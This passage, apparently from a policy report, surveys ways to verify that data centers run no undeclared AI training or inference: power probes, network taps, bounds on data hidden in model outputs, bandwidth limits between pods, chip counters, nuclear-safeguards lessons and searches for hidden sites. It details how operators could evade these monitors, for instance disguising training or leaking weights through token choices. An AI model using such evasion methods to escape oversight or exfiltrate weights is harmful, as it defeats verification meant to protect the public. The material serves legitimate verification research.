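Individual alarms would therefore not justify sending in inspectors, but the number of chips in alarm at once might still be informative. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, 11,000 an hour would mean about 30 chips in alarm at any moment. A hidden job running continuously on 1,000 chips would raise that number to over 1,000 if the monitors worked as they did in the test. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips were in alarm together or a few stayed in alarm for a long time.

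This depends on the false alarms being independent, which is unlikely in a data center where thousands of chips run the same software. An update that slightly changed how the chatbot used its chips could set off every monitor at once. The operator could declare the update in advance and let the verifier make new recordings, but each new recording would give the operator another chance to corrupt the reference.

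A facility-level meter produces far fewer false alarms but is less sensitive to small jobs. At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute trace, it would raise about three a day for the entire site, and a daily test that combines the day's traces would raise about one every three years. The verifier could use the site meter to look for large synchronized runs and put probes on a random sample of chips to look for smaller ones. As with random checks on chip-hours, 300 probes would probably find a job that occupied 1% of the chips, but they would raise about 34 false alarms an hour at the measured rate. The verifier would have to move the probes without warning.

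## Can monitoring every link and every chip leave no room for a hidden job?

A hidden job has to communicate as well as draw power. Someone has to send it code and data and collect the result, and chips that share the work have to exchange data. A verifier who monitored every cable could therefore look for traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. Chips also count their own activity, and the verifier could use these counts to monitor activity inside the chips, provided the prover can't falsify them.

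### From the cable to the audit

A network tap copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and the draft treaty-monitoring design by Cankaya use taps in much the same way:

1. The parties enclose a group of machines so that data can enter and leave only over a few known cables. Guards or cameras record who goes in and what they touch, and sensors listen for radio and sound signals.
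2. A device on each cable removes places where a message could hide outside the content itself. It overwrites arbitrary numbers in the packet headers and sends packets on at fixed times.
3. The device hashes the content and sends the verifier only the hashes. The prover stores the content, along with a list of which declared job each stretch of traffic belongs to.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to load the matching data into an isolated set of computers in its own building.
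5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared job on the recorded inputs, and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

A prover that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the declaration may be false or something may have broken, so the two sides have to investigate.

This check can test whether the prover's declaration is complete, which re-execution alone cannot do. The verifier samples from everything that crossed the cable, so an undeclared transfer is as likely to be sampled as any other.

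Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter, which at its simplest is two glass fibers fused together, sends part of the light down a second path and contains no circuits that could hide anything. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier, so the prover can recompute the hashes to check that no secrets are leaving. For the random numbers in step 2, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. In Cankaya's design, at least three sets of computers do the reruns, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. No verdict leaves the room until all three agree.

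Taps on the outer cables would be cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) estimates that a chatbot's output, with about 250 bytes of packaging around each token, comes to less than one gigabit a second for 256 chips and about 600 gigabits a second for 200,000 chips. Even if the traffic were 100 times as heavy, the parts would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the price of Colossus 1, xAI's $9.3 billion data center. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic.

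Explaining all that traffic may be harder than recording it. Much of it consists of remote logins, file transfers and messages that coordinate the machines. Cankaya lists as an open question how much of a server's output an operator could reproduce from its inputs. A rerun can't reproduce a chip's temperature reading, for example, so an agreement would have to limit how much data of that sort may leave the server.

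### How many bits can leave unexplained

The rerun in step 5 doesn't have to match perfectly to be useful. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that the verifier measure how well a permitted computation predicts the recorded output from the recorded inputs. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message in the output.

If the declared computation gives a token probability *p*, that token carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of unexplained information. A token with probability 1 carries none. If two tokens were equally likely, the operator could send one bit by choosing between them. Without any check, the operator could pick any token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 and send about 17 bits with each one.

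Suppose a rerun determines 99 of every 100 tokens, and the remaining one is a near tie between two candidates that rounding could decide either way. The operator can then hide at most one bit in every 100 tokens. A service that writes 100,000 tokens a second could leak up to 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights, or 8 × 10¹² bits, would take about 250 years.

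The 250-year figure is for a small service that produces 100,000 tokens a second. The fingerprinting proposal describes a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, so 50 of them could run that service. With 0.01 unexplained bits per token, the full cluster could leak a terabyte in about 23 days. To restore the 250-year figure, the verifier would have to reduce the unexplained part to one bit in every 400,000 tokens. A check that tolerates rounding differences is unlikely to achieve that, so at this scale the bound depends on the exact reruns that Cankaya has demonstrated for inference.

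*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best measured result with a tolerance. It limits the information that could leave to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token, which is about ten times worse than 0.01. The 200,000-chip cluster could then leak 40 megabits a second, or a terabyte in under three days, if every chip wrote at full speed and the operator controlled every output. In a summary of their study, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that inference servers actually produce about a terabyte of tokens a day. At 0.5% of that, leaking a terabyte would take 200 days. They also note that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to protect its weights, so AI companies have their own reasons to want this kind of check.

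Hidden messages in the text are by far the largest leak in the fingerprinting proposal. An operator could also send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at the normal rate. Radio signals and power lines could carry more because they bypass the tap. Cankaya thinks that jamming and filters could keep such channels below kilobits per second, but that blocking them completely is much less achievable. So once the text leaks no more than about 1,000 bits a second, better reruns would help the verifier little without better physical defenses.

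The bound limits how much data a hidden job can send out, but not how much computing it does. At 1,000 bits a second, a job could send out about 11 megabytes a day, more text than ten long novels. It might spend a month looking for a weakness in a rival's software and then send a one-page description in less than a minute. Training runs are much easier to exclude because a trained model is so large, but only if the prover needs to get the model out.

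A secretly trained model could also stay on the data center's disks until the agreement expired or the operator decided to break it openly. The taps on the outer cables would record no unexplained traffic. The fingerprinting proposal acknowledges that its device prevents the export of results from hidden work, but not the work itself. Regular memory wipes could destroy such a model before anyone used it.

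Explaining all the traffic doesn't account for all the chip time, because the prover can still pad its declared jobs. Baker and colleagues think the hardest padding to deal with is declared code that includes operations that don't affect the result and that the prover never ran. A verifier with network taps would therefore still need compute accounting.

### Taps inside the building

The verifier could also look for hidden work by tapping the cables between machines. Cankaya estimates that tapping the storage network would add 0.3% to 0.5% to a data center's cost, and tapping the network that connects the chips would add 0.2% to 1.5%. Storage traffic would show which models and datasets the chips loaded and when they saved their progress. The chips exchange far too much data to store in full, so the verifier would record random samples.

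Chips within a rack often communicate over copper, which is harder to tap than optical fiber. Tapping it would probably require help from the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. Racks are also getting larger. Google builds pods of more than 9,000 chips with their own internal network, and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending traffic through a tap placed between pods. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, like those in the example cluster, such a pod could perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, nearly three times the EU's threshold.

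### Pods that cannot train together

Restricting internal traffic may be easier than recording it. The verifier could divide the data center into pods, each large enough to run the model, and limit the links between them. The 128-chip groups described earlier are one version of this idea. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, a gradient (a full set of corrections to the parameters) takes up two terabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes 16,000 seconds, or more than four hours, whereas a training step normally takes around ten seconds. By contrast, two copies of a chatbot serving different customers don't need to exchange anything.

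Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a bandwidth limit between two servers with two A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. They set the limit at one megabyte a second. Image generation came closest, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need an exception for that. The limit would also have to increase with pod size, since they estimate that a 72-chip pod running DeepSeek's R1 model needs about 1.4 megabytes a second.

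They then tested DiLoCo, a published method for training with little communication. Each server trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the servers combine their copies. This reduced total traffic about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training, because each exchange produced a burst of traffic far larger than any in text inference.

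A hard limit of one megabyte a second would slow ordinary training about 2,000 times but the DiLoCo version only about 20 times. The ordinary run sent 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes a second, which took roughly an hour and a half. Under the limit, sending that data would take about 116 days, while sending the DiLoCo version's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours.

Other developers have reduced the traffic further. The team that trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them about 146 times. If this worked for a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps, each exchange would take less than four minutes over a one-gigabit link, and the chips would have five minutes of work between exchanges. A one-gigabit limit, which would delay an ordinary gradient by more than four hours, would therefore barely slow this run. With a limit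 of one megabyte a second, each exchange would take more than seven hours and the run would take about 90 times as long. Covenant-72B is far smaller than a frontier model, and only about 20 groups of chips trained it, so the method may work less well with a larger model and thousands of pods. Still, an agreement that based its limit on the size of an ordinary gradient could soon be out of date.

The size of the pods matters as much as the speed of the links, because the limit doesn't affect training within a pod. In 90 days, 128 chips like those in the example cluster could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ for training, but four times the proposed ceiling for fine-tuning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or a common kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the weights, both of which need less communication.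 They also describe their version as "trivially spoofable", because it runs as software on the prover's own machines.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more pessimistic, mainly because so much of reinforcement learning consists of inference. It concludes that communication limits at the level of current prototypes would hardly slow training. It lists three measures that could have a substantial effect: the stricter reruns already mentioned, the frequent memory wipes also mentioned (here, every few minutes), and proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory. When the post appeared, its writer knew of no prototype that met any of these standards, but a note added later predicts that some will within months.

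Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* also combines small pods with a traffic limit for each chip. It lets a verifier draw a more modest conclusion, that a developer either isn't training a frontier model at the site or is doing so at a prohibitive cost. "Frontier model" here means one at least ten times the size of today's largest.

A limit on speed alone also applies regardless of what the traffic is for. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* relies on a more basic difference between inference and training. Roughly, a workload is compartmentalized if it splits into small pieces, each of which depends only on a fixed model and a limited amount of new data. An answer to a million-token prompt depends on about two megabytes of text in addition to the model, whereas a training step depends on everything the previous steps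 changed. At the 16 bytes per parameter that common training methods use, that is 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, or eight million times as much. The paper argues that no data center could pass its checks while training a frontier model, even with an algorithm designed to defeat them. If that is right, the checks would also work against training methods that nobody has invented yet, unlike a limit based on today's traffic.

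### Records from inside the chip

An earlier scheme put the recorder on the chip. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chip's firmware (its built-in software) occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would collect these fingerprints from a random sample of chips and compare them with the developer's training transcripts. Governments would track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

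Even rare snapshots can catch a hidden job. Suppose a hidden training job takes up 1% of every chip's time and each chip saves one snapshot a day at a random moment. In 90 days, four chips save 360 snapshots, and the chance that at least one catches the job is about 97%. But this requires firmware that the prover can't alter or predict. Shavit warned that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. The scheme could only rule out training runs too large to run on those unmonitored chips.

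Remote attestation is the usual way to show that nobody has replaced a chip's firmware. The maker builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts up, it hashes its firmware and signs the hash with the key, and the verifier compares the hash with that of the approved version. Confidential computing applies the same idea to a program, which runs in protected memory meant to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing it. Nvidia has offered confidential computing in data-center chips since the H100.

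Attestation that a chip ran one program doesn't show what the chip did the rest of the time, and neither does a zero-knowledge proof of one answer. To support a claim that no hidden job ran, the attested firmware would have to log everything the chip ran, without gaps, and every chip in the building would have to report. The verifier would also need another way to account for each period when a chip was supposedly switched off.

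*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A secure processor sits next to the AI chip and controls an interlock on the chip's data connections. A secure enclosure protects the hardware, and another mechanism disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could block work that breaks the rules instead of only recording evidence of it, as a tap does. With a unit on every chip, the system would also cover the traffic inside a rack that optical taps miss, but operators would need new hardware.

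### What the existing counters reveal

Chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and similar figures. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these figures are enough to recognize training. Their classifier reads nine of them once a second and has no access to the code, data or weights. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, about 117 chip-hours in total. Many of the runs were disguised training. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognized 98.9% of the training and raised false alarms on 3.06% of the other work.

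A prover would probably use a disguise that the classifier had never encountered. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise, then repeatedly trained the classifier on all but one and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy averaged 95.2% for disguises designed without knowledge of how the classifier worked, but was between 43% and 87% for those whose designers had studied an earlier version of it. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This result is more relevant to frontier training, but these tests used at most eight GPUs.

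Even with the better figures, the classifier would raise many false alarms in a cluster of 100,000 chips. If 1,000 of the chips were secretly training, it would flag about 990 of them, along with about 3,000 of the other 99,000, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. As with current probes, the verifier would have to look for groups of chips that stayed suspicious for a long time. The classifier also can't detect hidden inference, because it only distinguishes chips that are training a model from chips that aren't.

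All these results depend on genuine counter readings. Rahman and Tajdari list three safeguards that the chips would need to stop a data center's operator from forging them: a protected way to read the counters, signed reports, and a secure start-up process for the monitoring software. A cloud company that wants to know whether its customers are training models is in a better position, because the customers control only their own programs and the company can read the counters itself.

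### The chip's maker or the guards at the door

Shavit's snapshots, attestation and protected counters all require the verifier to trust the company that made the chips. Anyone who obtained the signing keys could forge reports. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial vendor to resist a foreign government, let alone its own. A Chinese inspector at an American data center, for instance, would have to assume that Nvidia had not given the operator a way to falsify the reports.

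Inspecting the chips wouldn't rule out sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. FlexHEG's secure processor would have the same problem, although it could be much simpler than an AI chip and so easier to check.

With external taps, each side can use electronics it made itself and check what the other side's devices send. But both sides then depend heavily on the enclosure, because one overlooked cable or radio link would bypass every tap. The prover also takes on a new risk, because the computers that do the reruns would handle its weights and its customers' data while running programs the verifier chose. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits there could matter. The room housing these computers could be as small as three racks,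 so the prover could guard it much more strictly than the rest of the building.

Whether protected counters or external taps are better depends on who is checking whom. A government that regulates companies on its own territory may be willing to trust the chips' maker, and protected counters would then be cheap and would cover the inside of every rack. The case for external taps is stronger between rival governments. An inspector could also use both. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power that one chip reported with readings from a plug-in meter. The same comparison could catch crude forgeries, because a prover would have to invent counter readings that agreed with a meter it didn't control.

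As of late 2026, no complete system of either kind is ready for use between parties that distrust each other:

| Method | What exists | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on outer cables | Commercial taps, early trials for AI, and a device that cleans packet headers but that only one side can trust | A gateway that both sides can check, and the computers for the reruns |
| Limits between pods | Software tested on four GPUs, and a prototype that limits single trays | A limiter that the prover can't bypass, tested on a large cluster |
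| Counters on the chip | A classifier tested on nine types of GPU | Counters that the operator can't falsify |
| Attestation | Commercial chips that can attest to their firmware and to single programs | A log without gaps of everything a chip ran, including Shavit's snapshots |
| FlexHEG | Early work on tamper-resistant enclosures | The combined processor, interlock and enclosure |

The gateway is probably the quickest of these to build. The fingerprinting proposal estimates that developing it would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. A first demonstration would need only one inference server, one gateway and one server for the reruns. Specialists could then try to get the result of a hidden job past the gateway.

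## What does arms control teach about activity nobody declared?

A tap or a power meter can cover only the data centers that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore made the search for secret sites a separate subgoal, 2B. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium out of bombs. For its first few decades, it mainly checked whether these countries' declarations were true. After Iraq started a weapons program without declaring it, the agency put much more effort into checking whether declarations were complete.

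### Balancing the books on uranium

A nuclear plant takes stock of its material at the start and end of each accounting period and records everything that arrives or leaves in between. The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero at a site that handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. A plant that processes liquids, powders or gases almost never gets zero, because material sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the expected standard deviation of the material balance as 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) and 25% for a waste store.

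The agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, is 8 kilograms. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, a standard deviation of 1% is 80 kilograms. If inspectors raise an alarm when the missing amount exceeds two standard deviations, an honest plant has a 2.3% chance of an alarm each year. If the operator steals 8 kilograms, that chance rises only to 2.9%, so the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence against a theft of that size. This is why inspectors also use seals, cameras and interim checks.

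The glossary describes two ways to hide a theft in the accounts. In "diversion into MUF", the operator removes material, reports the remaining stock truthfully, and hopes that the loss will be attributed to measurement error. In "diversion into D", the operator records the missing material as still present, and inspectors can detect the loss only by measuring the containers. An operator could hide a computing job in the same two ways, by using chip-hours that the account leaves unexplained or by inflating another entry to cover it. The glossary also warns that an operator can adjust entries such as discarded waste to produce whatever MUF it wants. A data center operator could adjust declared idle time in the same way.

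### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The accounts included only the nuclear material that countries had declared. Traditional safeguards relied on the unstated assumption that these declarations were complete, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1999), and routine inspections covered only agreed points inside each facility. Inspectors had little chance of detecting secret work that used none of the declared material.

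*Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) recounts how Iraq ran a nuclear weapons program for a decade without detection, even though it had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a safeguards agreement. Most of the secret activities took place in undeclared buildings at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, according to Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office. The program came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors access to any person, document or technology. Even then, Iraq cleaned up its enrichment facilities and secretly destroyed equipment and documents. Inspectors uncovered much of the program through surprise visits and by analyzing particles wiped from surfaces. Iraq handed over large quantities of documents only in 1995, after the former supervisor of its weapons programs had left the country.

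In 1993 the IAEA began work on checking whether countries' declarations were complete. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which supplements existing safeguards agreements. Countries that accept it report on their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and can take environmental samples elsewhere. The reasoning is that a weapons program needs equipment, infrastructure and material and leaves traces in the environment. The more of this the agency can see, the harder it is for a country to keep a false declaration consistent.

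The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that, for a country with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the country also has the protocol, the agency can, after further evaluation, conclude that *all* its nuclear material did. Both conclusions mean that inspectors looked and found "no indication" of a violation, which is weaker than proof that there was none. In a 2026 statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU counted 75 countries that had received the broader conclusion and 63 with both agreements in force that were still under evaluation.

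### Reconstructing South Africa's past

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then took them apart and melted down the uranium. It signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991 without revealing what the uranium had been for. In recollections published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the inspector Demetrius Perricos says that South Africa presented several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium as its opening inventory. The IAEA had to work out whether that was all the country had ever made.

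The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance at South Africa's pilot enrichment plant. The agency's team collected operating records going back to the mid-1970s and electricity data from 1980 onward, and calculated how much uranium-235 had entered and left the plant. The plant had accounted carefully for its enriched uranium, but it had no formal program for checking its measurements of the leftover depleted uranium, which it considered to be of little value. This depleted uranium made up a large part of the balance. The plant's other records, including its electricity use, agreed with the declared production, and the team reported that it had found no evidence of an incomplete inventory.

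After the team made four more visits and reviewed many thousands of records, the discrepancy was much smaller. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) judges the balance consistent, given the usual uncertainties of such data. The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, which matched the declared amount. This estimate was much like compute accounting applied to the past. But the weapons program had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it received, and by March 1993 the government had destroyed most of the classified documents. The team also had not yet resolved a discrepancy at a second, larger enrichment plant.

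The 1992 report does not mention bombs. The team had visited a building at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. The finding was correct, but South Africa had dug two test shafts at Vastrap in 1976 and 1977. South Africa's president announced the former weapons program six months after the report. The inspectors had been right about how much uranium existed, but their accounts did not show what it had been used for, which is the main question about the chips in a data center.

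### Finding a data center that nobody declared

A search for hidden data centers can start with the number of chips in the world. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

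A million chips is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and there is no evidence that such a cluster exists. At the speed assumed for the example cluster, a million chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, six times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

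**Production and sales records** work best for new chips, because few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the fast memory they use, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. An agreement could require these companies to help track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. Tracking would miss chips sold before it began and chips that disappeared in transit. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis.

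**Satellite and aerial images** can reveal a data center by its cooling equipment, which depends on its size:

| Size, in H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for so small a building | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
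| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | 3.1 × 10²³ |

One image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four below that size. But even a site with 1,000 chips could exceed the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Images also show only the outside of a building. Baute writes that satellite pictures were far from sufficient to establish whether nuclear work was going on in Iraq between 1998 and 2002, when inspectors were absent.

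**Power records** can reveal a large load that hardly varies between day and night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 large crypto-mining sites. A load of 0.1 megawatts is typical of a mid-size business, of which there are millions. An operator with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

Inspections can establish what is inside a building if someone knows which building to inspect. Whistleblowers can identify the building, but a small site employs few people who could report it. Informants can also exaggerate or invent stories, as Baute found in the case of Iraq, and their claims are hard to check without inspectors on the ground.

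Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 chips or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000-chip figure relies on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

As the limit on computing falls, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of an agreement do. They are more optimistic about monitoring known sites, partly because the authorities can cut the power as a last resort. But that option is of little use under an agreement that lets data centers keep running, and verifiers would then need the methods described in earlier sections.

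### How much assurance is enough?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side wanted some inspections on the other's territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, and the United States asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical findings, and inspections also gave the other side opportunities to spy. The two countries never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

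A made-up example shows what the difference might have meant. Suppose that instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose which ones to inspect at random. If one of the tremors was a secret test, three inspections would have a 4% chance of finding it and seven would have a 10% chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 37% and 68%. Seven inspections would therefore be fairly likely to expose a testing program, though they would probably miss a single test.

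Even a low detection rate may be enough if the penalty is high. In 2007 the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. In its simplest form, the condition for deterring such an adversary is:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If the penalty for getting caught is ten times the gain from cheating, any detection rate above 10% makes cheating a net loss on average. In the earlier example of 1% diversion, a 95% chance of detection took about 300 random checks, but a 10% chance takes only 11. A very light audit might therefore deter a company that could lose its right to operate.

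The condition fails if the gain from cheating is large enough. Daley points out that a big lead in frontier AI might bring a lasting, decisive advantage. A government that believed this might cheat even if it was certain to be caught, as long as it could finish the model first. Deterrence also depends on the detection rate a would-be cheater expects, which may differ from the real one.

Iraq provides some evidence that inspections deter prohibited activity. Baute believes the inspectors' broad powers after 1991 were quite effective in preventing such activity on a significant scale, and by March 2003 the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived weapons program. But Iraq was also under sanctions, and inspectors had destroyed its equipment, so it is hard to tell how much the inspections contributed.

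More inspections can be harder to agree on, because the access that provides assurance can also expose secrets. Daley adds that better AI analysis worsens this problem by helping a verifier learn more from its monitoring data, including things it was not supposed to learn. This gives the other side a reason to resist sharing the data.

### When an alarm may be a fault

Detection deters only if it leads to a penalty. If half of all violations cause an alarm but the verifier can confirm only one in five of those, a cheater faces a 10% risk of a penalty rather than 50%. Many alarms will have innocent causes, as with the South African discrepancy, which shrank as inspectors learned more about the plant. In a data center, a failed check might come from a broken disk. Even when a hidden job is real, the operator might not know about it, as in the ROME report.

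Suppose one audit in 100 involves a hidden job, and each check catches 90% of hidden jobs and raises a false alarm in 5% of audits without one. After one alarm, the probability of a hidden job is only 15%. A second alarm from an independent check raises it to 77%, and a third raises it to 98%. The checks must fail for different reasons, because repeating a test with the same broken sensor adds almost no evidence.

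This is a good argument for agreeing on escalation steps in advance, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends. After a first alarm, for example, the operator might have to provide more detailed logs. If those didn't explain the alarm, a jointly controlled computer could rerun the work, and if the rerun didn't explain it either, inspectors could enter the building. Most honest operators would clear themselves before they had to reveal much. Without agreed steps, the two sides would have to negotiate access during a crisis, when any request could look like an attempt to spy.

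The parties also have to decide what happens if the operator refuses a check. Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% in June 2025, according to another EU statement published by the EEAS. The IAEA has been unable to verify this stock since then, and it could draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities. The EU blames Iran's lack of cooperation. In a reply quoted by the IAEA (2026), Iran argued that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". A verdict of "no conclusion" is useful because it means inspectors don't have to either clear a country or accuse it. An AI agreement would need to attach a consequence to that verdict, because otherwise a cheater would do better to refuse a check than to fail it.

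An investigation of a data center would also have to secure the evidence much faster than a nuclear investigation. The IAEA could spend another year on South Africa's discrepancy because the uranium and many of the records were still there. A data center's operator can erase its memory and logs in minutes or hours, so the first agreed step should be to preserve them.

### Where the analogy fails

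Inspectors can measure uranium after the fact, but not chip time. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas a training run may leave only a file that someone can copy and carry away. The chips themselves last, but they are more like enrichment machines than uranium, because counting them shows how much work they could have done but not what they did.

An undeclared enrichment plant is a serious breach in a country with comprehensive safeguards, but AI chips have many more lawful uses, and an undeclared room full of them might belong to a bank or a university. An agreement could remove this ambiguity by requiring owners to keep all AI chips in registered, monitored buildings, as a 2025 proposal by Scher and others does. Monitoring them all would be a much larger task than nuclear inspection. In 1999 the IAEA had more than 900 facilities under safeguards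 and carried out just over 2,200 inspections, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts.

The limit is also less stable. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model. Negotiators would have to lower the limit over time, so it would cover smaller and less visible sites.

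AI chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they wear out and become outdated much sooner, while plutonium remains usable for thousands of years. If an agreement kept new chips out of secret sites, the hidden stock would gradually lose value, though better algorithms would offset some of the loss.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI but have announced no arrangement for checking each other's computing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The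 AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Neither statement specifies a limit that an inspector could check.

Researchers are further along than the governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explore how the United States and China could turn shared goals into specific claims that each could verify. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on November 24, and its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. They say the available methods vary in maturity and call for more research, testing and contact with the authorities and industry.

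Daley suggests that the two governments might accept mutual warning more readily than a cap on AI development. Each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and allow monitoring of it, but could still carry it out. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access if it found evidence of a violation. Daley thinks the deal is most plausible while neither side can be certain that a lead would last.

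## How much can a language model reason without writing it down?

An inspector who suspects undeclared work in a data center can start by counting chip-hours. Total computation is less helpful inside a language model, because most of the billions of unwritten operations behind each token run in parallel. Far fewer can run in sequence, each using the result of the last, before the model has to write a token. The number of sequential operations depends on the model's design, and a verifier can calculate an upper limit for it.

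### Layers and written tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it up through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen to a little over a hundred. Each layer updates the state using what the layer below produced for that token and earlier ones. Information can therefore move up the stack and forward through the text, but not back down. A result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only when the model picks a token, which becomes part of the input to the next forward pass.

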